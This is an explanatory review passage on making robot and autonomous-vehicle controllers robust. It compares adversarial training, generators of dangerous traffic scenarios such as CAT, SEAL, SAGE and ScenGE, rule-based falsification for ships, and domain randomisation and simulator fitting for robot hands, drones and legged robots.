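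*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, examined whether newer techniques had solved the problem. The researchers trained 456 networks across three tasks. In the driving task, networks learned from a human driver to predict road curvature from camera images, then steered a simulated car. The training images came from summer and winter. For each combination of model and budget, the researchers ran 400 simulations, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions.

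Most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. After adversarial training with the larger budgets, no network could drive safely even in those seasons. Larger networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, performed better than the small baseline, but adversarial training made every type of network worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. Even the largest budget allowed changes of only eight brightness levels per pixel, far less than nightfall causes, which may explain why the training didn't help at night. It doesn't explain why the training made performance worse.

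The results are clearest for the gesture task. The table shows accuracy on 459 new, unaltered images and robust accuracy on validation images under an attack of up to eight levels. ResNet50 is a standard image network, and ViT-Large is the largest vision transformer in the study. Weight perturbation is a stronger form of adversarial training that also adds harmful noise to the network's weights.

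| Network | Training budget | Accuracy on new images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 | 93.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet50 | 4 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| ResNet50 | 8 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| ViT-Large | 0 | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| ViT-Large | 8 | 47.2 | 58.0 |
| ViT-Large with weight perturbation | 8 | 88.9 | 89.7 |

ResNet50 lost about 25 points of ordinary accuracy at a budget of four. The last row is strong evidence that such a loss is avoidable. With weight perturbation, ViT-Large withstood most attacks and was at least as accurate on new images as the same network with ordinary training. It was about five points less accurate than the best network with ordinary training, a smaller vision transformer that scored 94.1%. The robust accuracy was measured against one kind of gradient attack, so it does not certify that the network is robust.

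Network size may be part of the explanation. Lechner and colleagues cite a theorem that a network needs at least n × d parameters to smoothly fit n examples of d numbers each. The gesture task has about 1,800 training images of 256 by 256 colour pixels, so it would need roughly 360 million parameters. ViT-Large has 304 million and ResNet50 has 24 million. This estimate is rough because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Size alone wasn't enough, since ViT-Large did badly at a budget of eight without weight perturbation. In the laser task, making the certified networks up to 16 times larger raised accuracy by only a few points, and none reached the 80% that the researchers considered necessary for acceptable performance on the physical robot.

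It is unclear how far these losses apply to reinforcement learning. Unlike a reinforcement-learning controller, Lechner and colleagues' networks never practised recovering from their mistakes. The more recent reinforcement-learning studies report worse performance in ordinary conditions, including Wendl and colleagues' slower drone, CARRL's lower speed and *TCRL*'s lower reward, but none of these resembles the collapse in the driving simulations. However, their tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions, where adversarial training did particular harm to the imitation-trained drivers. Wei and colleagues varied the traffic density, and CARRL kept a lead of at least 26.5 percentage points in success rate. But all of those runs included an attack, and none changed the sensor readings as much as autumn or nightfall changes a camera image.

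## Generating dangerous traffic and other failure scenarios

To train a controller for dangers such as a driver who cuts in too closely, researchers give the adversary control of another car, pedestrian or ship. Pushing the controlled car or falsifying its sensor readings cannot reproduce this behaviour. The adversary decides only where the other road user or ship goes and when, and leaves the physics and sensors unchanged. Such a program, called a scenario generator, searches for behaviour that makes the current controller fail. The controller trains on the result, and the search then starts again because the updated controller has different weaknesses.

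### One training loop, step by step

Many driving-scenario generators alter a recorded traffic scene, which keeps the road layout and most of the traffic realistic. Zhang, Peng, Li and Zhou (2023) took this approach in closed-loop adversarial training (CAT). *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) describes CAT's steps and uses it as a baseline for its own method.

The loop begins with the simulator replaying a scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The controller takes over one car, and a second car that interacted with it becomes the adversary. All other road users repeat their recorded movements. A neural network trained to predict traffic receives the map and the first second of the recording, and generates 32 plausible paths for the second car over the next eight seconds.

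The algorithm has stored the controller's paths from its last five runs through this scene. It checks each of the 32 candidates against those five runs to see whether the outlines of the two cars would overlap at the same moment. It then picks the candidate that collides with the most runs at the earliest time, or the one that comes closest if none collides. The second car follows that path while the controller drives, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the controller. The new run then replaces the oldest stored one. Early in training, most scenes stay as recorded, but the share of altered scenes grows over time.

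Suppose the controller passed a slip road at a steady speed in all five stored runs. One candidate path stays on the slip road and causes no collisions, a second merges late and causes a collision in two runs, and a third merges early and causes one in four. CAT picks the early merge. Once the controller learns to slow down before the slip road, the early merge passes safely in front of it. The late merge may now cause a collision in most of the recent runs, in which case CAT picks that instead.

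This is the min-max objective with the adversary limited to 32 predicted paths. Finding the worst one takes some geometry instead of a second network that has to learn by trial and error. The drawback is that the chosen path is fixed in advance and aimed at where the controller drove before. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that CAT's paths caused a collision in 95% of scenes when the targeted car replayed its recorded drive, but in only 30% when a controller trained by reinforcement learning was driving and could react.

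### The scenario could happen, and a good driver could survive it

A scenario has to be plausible to be useful for training. A generator that searches only for collisions will find some implausible ones. Nie and colleagues give examples of cars that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to reach their target. A controller trained on such cars may learn to keep far away from all traffic.

A generated scenario also has to be survivable. If the controller is driving at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) and another car cuts in ahead at a steady 10 m/s, the controller must lose the 6.7 m/s difference within the gap d to avoid a collision by braking alone. This takes a deceleration of 6.7²/(2d). With a gap of 5 metres, that is 4.5 m/s², firm but ordinary braking. With a gap of 2 metres, it is 11.2 m/s², more than the 9.8 m/s² available to the braking car in the earlier example. A generator that counts collisions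 will rank the 2-metre gap higher, but a controller that crashes whatever it does learns almost nothing, like the walking robot whose adversary topples it at every start.

Researchers enforce plausibility in several ways. SAGE, a generator built by Nie and colleagues, first sorts candidate paths by whether they stay on the road and avoid the other traffic. Any path that passes ranks above any path that fails, however dangerous the latter. Among the paths that pass, SAGE rewards danger and penalises harsh acceleration, excessive turning and spinning at low speed. Another way is to subtract a penalty for leaving the road, but the reward for danger can outweigh the penalty. Under SAGE's scoring formula, a collision a quarter of the way through the scene earns 7.5 points, while a near miss at 5 metres earns 0.37. With a penalty of 5 points, a path that crossed a pavement to cause the collision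 would still score 2.5 and rank above the near miss.

The table compares three generators by Nie and colleagues' measures, with the other car replaying its recorded drive. Lower penalties mean more plausible behaviour.

| Generator | Scenes ending in a collision (%) | Penalty for unnatural behaviour | Penalty for crossing lines | Difference from recorded accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.9 | 8.94 | 9.08 | 1.56 |
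| SEAL | 63.9 | 3.02 | 11.61 | 1.54 |
| SAGE, most dangerous setting | 76.2 | 1.43 | 1.08 | 2.10 |

SAGE does best on the two penalties, which its training targeted, but its accelerations are less like the recorded ones than the other generators' are. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds coherent but rare behaviour, though the figure would look the same if its cars simply accelerated and braked harder than people do. Stoler and colleagues measured plausibility only by statistical distance from the recorded behaviour, averaged over turning, acceleration and leaving the road. By that measure, SEAL's cars (0.108) were closer to real driving than CAT's (0.167). Whether one generator is more realistic than another therefore depends on the measure.

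Whether a generated scenario is survivable gets less attention. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejects scenarios in which no controller could avoid a collision, mainly by requiring the other traffic to respect lane directions, signals and right of way. Its example of a scenario to reject is a car forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic, yet wrong-way drivers are one of the five categories in its tests. These are compatible if the controller can see the wrong-way car early enough to avoid it, but a rule about lane directions can't determine whether it can.

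A more direct check is to let a competent driver try the scenario. Nie and colleagues did something close to this with a rule-based driver that receives exact positions, predicts collisions and slows down to avoid them. It crashed in 18% of the scenarios that CAT built against it and 20% of the most dangerous scenarios from SAGE, so at least four-fifths were survivable. The rest may have been impossible to survive, or they may have required swerving, which this driver's collision avoidance does not include.

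Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on when the scenario starts. In the cut-in example, a gap of 2 metres is too short once the other car has moved over, but a driver who had slowed on seeing that car drift towards the lane line would have had more room. A filter that checks only the last moment would therefore discard a scenario that could teach defensive driving. Another option is to select scenarios by how much the controller can still learn from them, which excludes both impossible and trivial ones.

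### Testing on somebody else's scenarios

Stoler and colleagues object to the common practice of training a controller against one generator and then testing it on new scenarios from the same generator. Because the style of attack stays the same, a controller that has learned only to anticipate that style will score well.

Their own generator, SEAL, keeps CAT's 32 candidate paths but changes how it ranks them. A neural network predicts two scores for each path:

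closeness = exp(−d/8)

disruption = 1 − exp(−D/8)

Here d is the smallest distance between the two cars in metres, and D is the distance between the controller's path and its path in the previous run, summed over all time steps. A pass at 4 metres scores 0.61 for closeness. If the pass also pushes the controller half a metre off its earlier path for 16 steps, D is 8 and disruption scores 0.63. SEAL adds the two scores, so a manoeuvre that forces the controller to swerve raises the total even without a crash.

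SEAL's car also reacts. It follows the chosen path at first, then switches to a learned policy shortly before the two cars are expected to be closest. This policy combines one-second skills, such as cutting in or braking hard, that preceded crashes in earlier simulated drives. Stoler and colleagues call these skills human-like, but the drives came from a simple rule-based driver in the simulator.

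The researchers trained controllers with each of three generators and with none, four times each. The third generator, GOOSE, uses reinforcement learning to bend the other car's recorded path. They then tested all the controllers in five kinds of scene, including 100 unaltered recorded scenes selected for risky interactions. The table gives the median percentage of scenes in which the controller reached its destination.

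| Trained with | GOOSE's scenes | CAT's scenes | SEAL's scenes | Ordinary recorded scenes | Risky recorded scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 41 | 32 | 33 | 48 | 28 |
| GOOSE | 37 | 25 | 26 | 44 | 19 |
| CAT | 35 | 32 | 31 | 50 | 24 |
| SEAL | 44 | 42 | 38 | 59 | 38 |

On the risky recorded scenes, controllers trained with CAT or GOOSE did worse than those trained without an adversary. The crash rate on these scenes was 38% with or without CAT. Even on the scenes CAT generated, training with it did not raise the success rate. Crashes with other cars fell from 46% to 32% there, but the controller left the road in 40% of the scenes, up from 22%.

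The SEAL-trained controllers came first in every column. Stoler and colleagues report an advantage of more than 20%, which is the average of the relative gains over the best alternative in each column. The lead ranges from 3 percentage points on GOOSE's scenes to 10 on CAT's scenes and the risky recorded ones. The result on the risky recorded scenes is the most convincing, because no generator had altered them.

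All of these controllers drove poorly, however. The best reached its destination in 59% of the ordinary scenes, whereas replaying the human driver's path succeeded in every one. CAT's deficit of four percentage points on the risky scenes is about four scenes out of 100. The results do not establish that CAT makes controllers worse, but they provide no evidence that its benefits carry over to real risky traffic.

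### SAGE in ordinary traffic

Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. SAGE consists of two copies of the path-predicting network that CAT uses. One copy learns to favour danger over realism by nine to one, and the other has the opposite weighting. At run time, SAGE blends the two networks' weights:

θ = (1 − λ)·θ_realistic + λ·θ_dangerous

Raising λ makes the traffic more dangerous, and the generator doesn't need retraining for each level of danger. When the other car replayed its recorded drive, the collision rate rose from 16% at the most realistic setting to 50% at the middle setting and 76% at the most dangerous. During the controller's training, λ rises gradually, and the share of altered scenes grows from 10% at the start to 90% halfway through.

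The researchers trained controllers on 300 recorded scenes and tested them on 70 others. One alternative was a rule-based generator that draws a smooth curve from the other car's position into the controller's future path. The table gives the results in ordinary recorded traffic, with no adversary.

| Trained with | Share of route completed | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
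| No adversary | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 9.03 |
| Rule-based generator | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.00 | 6.00 |
| CAT | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 7.21 |
| SAGE | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 9.27 |

SAGE's controller completed clearly more of the route than CAT's, and the evidence suggests it was about as safe. Its collision rate was slightly lower (0.16 compared with 0.18), but the error ranges overlap almost entirely, and the difference is between one and two scenes out of 70.

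Controllers trained with the less plausible generators, the rule-based one and CAT, drove more slowly than the controller trained with no adversary. The rule-based generator's controller had the fewest collisions of all, but it was a third slower and completed less of the route. SAGE's controller did not slow down, which fits the argument that controllers learn specific responses from plausible threats and general caution from implausible ones. But SAGE also raised the danger gradually, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of plausibility.

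Nie and colleagues then tested the same controllers on altered versions of held-out scenes. These are the collision rates:

| Trained with | SAGE's scenes | CAT's scenes | Rule-based generator's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Rule-based generator | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| CAT | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| SAGE | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

In each column, the controller trained with that column's generator has the lowest rate, as expected from Stoler and colleagues' objection, although some margins are tiny. Some of the learning transfers, since every adversarially trained controller beat the ordinary one in every column. However, all three generators alter the same kind of recorded scene in the same simulator, so this is transfer between fairly similar conditions. Training with several generators at once might widen the transfer, much as Vinitsky and colleagues proposed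 for adversaries that apply forces, but neither study tried it. Nie and colleagues also did not train a controller with SEAL, so these experiments don't show which of the two newer methods produces the better driver.

### Threats written by language models

CAT, SEAL and SAGE all redirect a car that was already in the recording, so they can't add a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) present ScenGE, which uses a language model to invent such threats. ScenGE starts from a short description of a harmless scene. The language model looks up relevant entries in a small library of traffic regulations, driving-test questions and common types of crash, then proposes one road user whose position and behaviour would endanger the car being tested.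 A template turns the proposal into a program for the CARLA simulator.

In its second stage, ScenGE picks the four of ten background cars whose movements matter most to the encounter and adjusts their paths. The adjustments bring them closer to the test car, so it has less room to swerve, and place them between the test car and the threat, so it detects the threat later. Adjusting six cars instead of four reduced the share of scenes with collisions from 82% to 78%. Liu and colleagues suspect that too much odd behaviour prompts the controller to drive cautiously.

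ScenGE reports a collision rate 31.96% higher than earlier generators'. This is the difference in percentage points between its 82.0% and the average of five alternatives. The best alternative, ChatScene, which also uses a language model, reached 75.1%, about 7 points below ScenGE.

A generator that causes more collisions is better at exposing failures, but not necessarily better for training. Liu and colleagues tested training value separately by retraining a controller on scenes from eight routes for each of eight traffic situations, then testing it on the remaining two routes. The controller crashed in 3.1% of test scenes after training with ScenGE, compared with 4.3% for ChatScene and between 13.5% and 21.6% for the other four generators. The paper's text calls this a reduction of 3.1%, but 3.1% is the crash rate after training. If each test route had ten variants, as in the rest of the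 study, the test had 160 scenes, and the gap between ScenGE and ChatScene is about two crashes. The more reliable finding is that these two language-model systems both did far better than the older generators.

Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of 40 scenarios and rated their plausibility 4.77 out of 5 on average, although they saw no videos from other generators for comparison. The researchers also staged two scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, 15 times each. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from cover in 11 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9. It coped in the remaining runs, so neither scenario was impossible to handle. These tests confirm that the threats are real for that vehicle, but the researchers did not test whether retraining would have helped it.

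Do and colleagues argue that language models tend to generate scenarios that are dangerous in general, whereas training should target the particular controller's weaknesses. Two controllers may hit the same oncoming car, one because it never responded and the other because it responded too late. A generator given only the collision can't distinguish these cases. Their system, SPHINX, therefore examines the controller's network first. It maps which parts of the camera image influence the output, estimates how uncertain each command is, and measures how abruptly the commands change. A model that handles both images and text uses this evidence to write a diagnosis, and a language model turns the diagnosis into new scenarios.

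In one example, a controller faced a car coming the wrong way. It kept the throttle slightly open and braked fully only in the last frame shown. SPHINX diagnosed hesitation and generated scenes that required an early decision. The retrained controller released the throttle and braked at about 40% of full force well before the car was close.

Do and colleagues retrained four driving networks, most of which had learned by imitation. Averaged over five kinds of critical scene, the networks' success rates were 22 to 37% before retraining, 42 to 54% after retraining with ChatScene, and 86 to 93% after retraining with SPHINX. But the test set pooled critical scenes from all the generators compared, including SPHINX. Stoler and colleagues' objection applies to the SPHINX scenes, and the paper doesn't report results separately for each generator. It also reports no results for ordinary traffic, so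 more cautious driving in general could account for some of the gain.

### Searching for violations of written rules

A controller can behave dangerously without hitting anything. For example, two ships may pass safely only because one of them corrected the other's mistake. Falsification looks for such cases by searching for scenarios in which the controller breaks a formally stated rule. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

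They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Each rule has a margin, which is positive when the controller complies and negative when it does not. For the rule "always stay 500 metres away", the margin is the smallest distance during the run minus 500. For "turn by at least 20 degrees at some point", it is the largest turn minus 20. Because the margin measures how close a run came to a violation, a search program can move towards scenarios with smaller margins.

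The study covers the three situations in which the controller's ship has to give way: crossing, meeting head-on and overtaking. Once such an encounter has lasted for a set time, the ship must make a clear change of course within a time limit and remove the risk of collision within twice that limit. A ship that never meets another complies with these "if … then" rules automatically, which makes it harder to search for violations. Müller and colleagues therefore compute two margins. Until an encounter occurs, the search reduces the margin that measures how far the ships are from one. After that, it reduces the margin by which the controller complies. They also add a large constant to the score of every scenario without an encounter, so that the search always ranks scenarios with one as more promising.

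The search varies the other ship's sequence of accelerations and turns while the current controller steers its own ship in response. It stops when it finds a violation or reaches its limit on attempts. The researchers compared three standard search algorithms, all of which need only the margin from each simulation run. New scenarios replace the oldest ones in a fixed-size pool, and the controller trains with PPO on random draws from the pool.

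The design builds on work from 2020 by Wang and colleagues, who trained a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control on counterexamples. They found the counterexamples with the cross-entropy method, which samples many scenarios, keeps those closest to failure, samples new ones around them and repeats. Müller and colleagues report that this improved the controllers' safety and generalisation. Their own method searches for violations of more complicated rules, with conditions and deadlines. In simulations of two ships on the open sea, they found that falsification supplied more relevant training scenarios and led to more consistent compliance. Busy waters would be a harder test, because a ship there may have to give way to one vessel and hold its course for another.

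The other ship in these scenarios must obey the rules, so that any violation is the controller's fault. This solves much of the plausibility problem and probably most of the survivability problem, since the rules exist to make encounters resolvable. However, real captains and drivers break rules, and a controller trained only with law-abiding traffic gets no practice with a car that runs a red light. ScenGE instead uses its library of regulations as a list of rules for the adversary to break. A controller trained only with such adversaries may expect every car to run red lights. Neither kind of generator reproduces how often these offences happen, so a controller's failure rate in generated scenarios is not an estimate of its failure rate on the road or at sea.

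## Randomising the physics and appearance of the simulator

Domain randomisation varies settings such as the road's grip and the car's weight, which traffic generators leave unchanged. It draws these settings at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones. It is mainly used to prepare a controller for the differences between a simulator and a real machine, so more of the evidence on it comes from physical robots and drones.

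### A new machine in every episode

At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for every randomised setting, usually with all values in a range equally likely. It builds the simulated machine with those values and runs the controller, and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO learns from a batch of these episodes. If ξ stands for one complete set of drawn values and p_ξ for the transition probabilities that result, training looks for

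max over π of E_ξ[R(π, p_ξ)]

where E_ξ is the average over the draws. Adversarial training would put a minimum in place of that average.

Three machines illustrate the ranges. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained a 19-kilogram robot to walk on two legs. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained racing drones. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand at OpenAI.

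| Setting | Range in training | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Extra load | −1 to 3 kg | Two-legged robot |
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.4 to 1.2 | Two-legged robot |
| Motor response time | 0.01 to 0.1 s | Racing drone |
| Length of a control step | 0.05 to 0.13 s | Robot hand |
| Gravity | 6 to 14 m/s² | Robot hand |
| Mass of the cube | 36 to 158 g | Robot hand |

Mass and friction usually stay fixed for a whole episode, while sensor noise can change at every step. Akkaya and colleagues applied one sensor error throughout each episode, as a badly calibrated sensor would, and added a new one at each step. They also disturbed the simulated robot hand with neural networks that had random weights, rather than a trained adversary, to represent effects they had not modelled. They varied the lighting, camera positions, materials and background in the camera images.

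Which parameters to randomise depends on the task. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training system for small drones, mainly varies the starting conditions and a few features of each task. For obstacle avoidance, it adds noise to the reciprocal of the distance to each point in the camera's view. An error of 0.01 per metre changes the measured distance by about a centimetre for an object 1 metre away and by about a metre for one 10 metres away. The error therefore grows with distance, much as it does in a stereo camera. The system's controllers also flew real drones even though training added no noise to the drone's measured state, so more randomisation is not always necessary.

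### One cautious response, or a guess at the current settings

Suppose a machine is x metres from its target, and a command u moves it by b·u, where b is the strength of its motor. The controller sends u = −Kx, which leaves an error of (1 − bK)x. If training always uses b = 1, the best K is 1, because the first command then removes the whole error. On a machine with b = 3, the same controller overshoots the target and doubles the error at every step.

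If training draws b = 1 and b = 3 equally often, K = 0.4 gives the lowest average squared error after one step. It leaves the weak machine with 60% of its error and makes the strong one overshoot the target by 20% of its original error. Both machines now reach the target, but more slowly than they would with a controller made for each. If the stronger motor has b = 9, K falls to about 0.12 and the weak machine keeps 88% of its error at each step.

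A controller with memory can send the same cautious first command, measure how far the machine moved, and work out b. Its second command can then remove all the remaining error, however wide the range was. In practice, the memory is either a recurrent network or a window of recent readings and actions, and the controller has to learn how to use it during training.

Dai and colleagues' simulated tests show how much this can matter. Their robot either carried 15 kilograms, about 80% of its own weight, or walked on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Both conditions fell outside the narrow ranges in the table above but within the wide ranges, which included loads up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5. The third method, rapid motor adaptation (RMA), used the wide ranges and also gave the controller an estimate of current conditions, inferred from recent readings.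 The table below shows the percentage of ten-second walking commands the robot completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Heavy load | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3 | 54 |
| Wide ranges | 0 | 0 |
| Wide ranges with RMA | 70 | 95 |

The robot trained on wide ranges scored zeros even though it stayed stable, because it walked on its knees in a deep crouch, which the researchers counted as failure. This is the kind of over-caution one would expect from the motor example. RMA recovered most of the performance, although its results with the heavy load varied a lot between training runs.

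Memory does not always help. Ferede and colleagues found no clear improvement when they gave their drone controller its last few states or actions or, in one version, the true values of the randomised settings. They call this result unexpected and suggest that longer training might change it.

Regret is the gap between the best return achievable in a setting and the return the controller obtains there, so it is never negative. If training draws from N equally likely settings and the real machine matches one of them, the regret on that machine is at most N times the average. With 1,000 settings and an average regret of 0.1 points, regret on the real machine could still be 100 points. Wider randomisation ranges raise N, and a controller without memory often can't bring the average close to zero, because no single response suits every setting. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality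 Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, cite work by Chen and colleagues that bounds the loss from transfer and gives conditions under which randomisation can succeed without any data from the real machine.

If the real machine matches none of the draws, the guarantees weaken quickly. Suppose a simulator and a machine reach the same next state 99.9% of the time at each step. The probability that they match for all of 1,000 steps is only 37% (0.999^1000), so a bound based on this figure allows for losing most of the return. In a simulator without noise, an error of one gram can make every next state slightly different, and the bound then gives no information. Confidence in transfer therefore comes mostly from trials with real machines.

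### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI's robot hand is the historical example of choosing randomisation ranges by algorithm. The team had spent months adjusting the ranges manually to teach the hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomisation (ADR) to set the ranges instead.

Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) starts with the range for each simulator setting reduced to a single value, based on measurements of the real robot hand. From time to time, it fixes one setting at an edge of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and counts how many goals the controller achieves. When it has enough of these results, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, that edge moves outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves inwards. The controller therefore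 faces harder conditions only after it has managed easier ones. Controllers trained from scratch on fixed ranges taken from ADR learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

Each controller then had ten trials on the real hand. A trial ended after 50 successful turns of the block, or earlier if the hand dropped it or time ran out.

| Training ranges | Training time | Mean turns in simulation | Mean turns on the real hand |
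|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest run | Longer, with more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two controllers with 13.8 days of training. They did about equally well in simulation, where the tests used the hand-set ranges, but the ADR controller completed five times as many turns on the real hand. Controllers with similar simulated scores can evidently differ greatly in how well they transfer. The three ADR snapshots came from a single run, during which the ranges grew to about 2.7 times their early width on average. Training time also increased, so the improvement between snapshots is not due to width alone.

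Manually set ranges also became outdated. The team's earlier controller averaged 18.8 turns when it was new, but 4.0 on the modified 2019 hand.

The Rubik's cube was much harder. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the controller had to carry them out with one hand. The test sequence needed 43 successful moves, 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. With hand-set ranges, the controller averaged 1.8 moves. The best ADR controller averaged 26.8, got through at least half the sequence in six trials out of ten, and completed it in two. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Both successes relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the angles came from cameras instead, the average fell to 12.8 moves and no trial succeeded. Training for the cube used roughly 13,000 years of simulated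 experience.

Randomising appearance had an even clearer effect on the network that located the cube from camera images. Without randomisation, its average orientation error was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images, which made its real-world estimates useless. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the controller, a recurrent network, was using its memory to adapt. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average and later flips took about 4. Wiping the network's memory partway through slowed the next flips, but the times then recovered. When the researchers disabled a random finger joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined. A small separate network was more than 80% accurate at predicting from the contents of the memory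 whether the cube was larger than average, but it did little better than chance for the cube's mass.

On the real hand, the controller seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, or after it had been stuck on one rotation for a while. The researchers suspect that its memory had not yet stored the relevant properties of the cube, or had lost them, though they did not measure this. Early failures would matter in a safety-critical machine, because a car that learns how slippery the road is from its first skid may crash during that skid.

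### Racing drones

Ferede and colleagues made the clearest comparison of range widths on real hardware. They measured the parameters of two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. They then trained networks with every parameter varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30% around its measured value. A further network, the general one, trained on ranges broad enough to cover both drones. Each network flew three 12-second runs through a figure-eight course of seven gates, the first on a full battery and the last on a nearly empty one. These are the results for the smaller drone, with average scores on the training reward:

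| Randomisation | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in three real flights | Score in simulation | Score in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5, 5, 7 | 80.9 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 46 | 39, 39, 38 | 78.0 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 43 | 36, 35, 35 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| 30% | 41 | 37, 37, 37 | 60.6 | 53.6 |
| General network | 42 | 31, 31, 31 | 69.8 | 49.3 |

The network trained without randomisation performed best in simulation but failed in real flight, even though its simulator used values measured on the same drone. Varying these values by 10% was enough to fix this. Wider ranges narrowed the gap between the simulated and real scores, but mainly by lowering the simulated score. The general network flew both drones, whereas networks trained for one drone crashed in almost every simulated flight of the other.

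The ranking of 10, 20 and 30% is less certain than the failure at zero, because the three flights in each row used the same trained network and so don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The draining battery did change the real machine during the tests, and performance hardly varied. A more demanding test alters the machine on purpose, as *SkyJEPA* (2026) does by adding a payload to a 1.3-kilogram drone or swapping its propellers for outdoor flights.

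### Measuring the machine first

A developer with limited time on a real machine can use that time to measure its parameters, or can skip the measurements and train on wider parameter ranges. Rizvi and Tomar compared the two options on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real machine, and each test run on it gave noisy data for estimating those two values.

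With no measurements, controllers scored around −771 (higher is better). Training on the whole plausible range of settings, which included the true values, gave −749, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Five test runs raised the score to about −420 and ten to −344, and further measurement added little. Once any data were available, varying the settings by 50% around the estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Without data, a wide range helped only when the true values were far from the engineer's first guess.

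This seems to contradict the drone results, where measured values alone failed. The likely explanation is that Rizvi and Tomar's simulator could reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly once it had the right two numbers, as they stress. No parameter values make a drone simulator exact, so some variation is needed to cover the remaining error. Rizvi and Tomar's wide-range controllers may also have needed more training than the fixed 75,000 steps.

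Legged robots provide the strongest case for taking measurements on real hardware. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) hung a robot in the air and moved all its joints at gradually increasing speed for about 20 seconds. They then replayed the same commands in 4,096 parallel simulations to find the parameters that best reproduced the recorded motion. They fitted the effective inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints. In training, they still randomised the ground friction, the terrain and occasional pushes, but kept the robot's own dynamics fixed.

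ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 53 kilograms, lost its balance within about three seconds of walking forwards when its controller was trained without the fitted parameters, and a crane caught it. With a controller trained using those parameters, it walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s. In an endurance test on a 400-metre track, ANYmal walked 4.1 kilometres on one battery charge. A second robot, Tytan, walked 6.1 kilometres in 104 minutes.

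The researchers report that ANYmal used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than in an earlier test. They credit the fitted simulator, which let the robot walk with straighter knees. But the earlier test used an older version of the robot in warmer weather, and the new controller's reward also penalised energy use. The experiment shows that fitting the simulator to measurements can be enough, but not that it works better than randomisation, because no controller in the ANYmal comparison trained with randomised joint dynamics.

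Sometimes a simulator needs a new component before any parameter values can make it accurate. In OpenAI's original simulation, the two outer joints of each finger moved by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand one bends before the other. Changing the friction or mass values would not have reproduced that sequence. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon and pulleys, fitted their parameters to recorded motion, and reported a significant improvement. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) describes a real robot that could walk while its simulated copy fell over with default motor parameters, but walked once those parameters were fitted.

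Measuring physical parameters can also give the wrong values. In simulated tests, Dai and colleagues fitted the load and the ground friction to recorded motion. Under the heavy load, the resulting controller completed 96% of commands. On the slippery surface, the fitting procedure estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting controller completed none of them.

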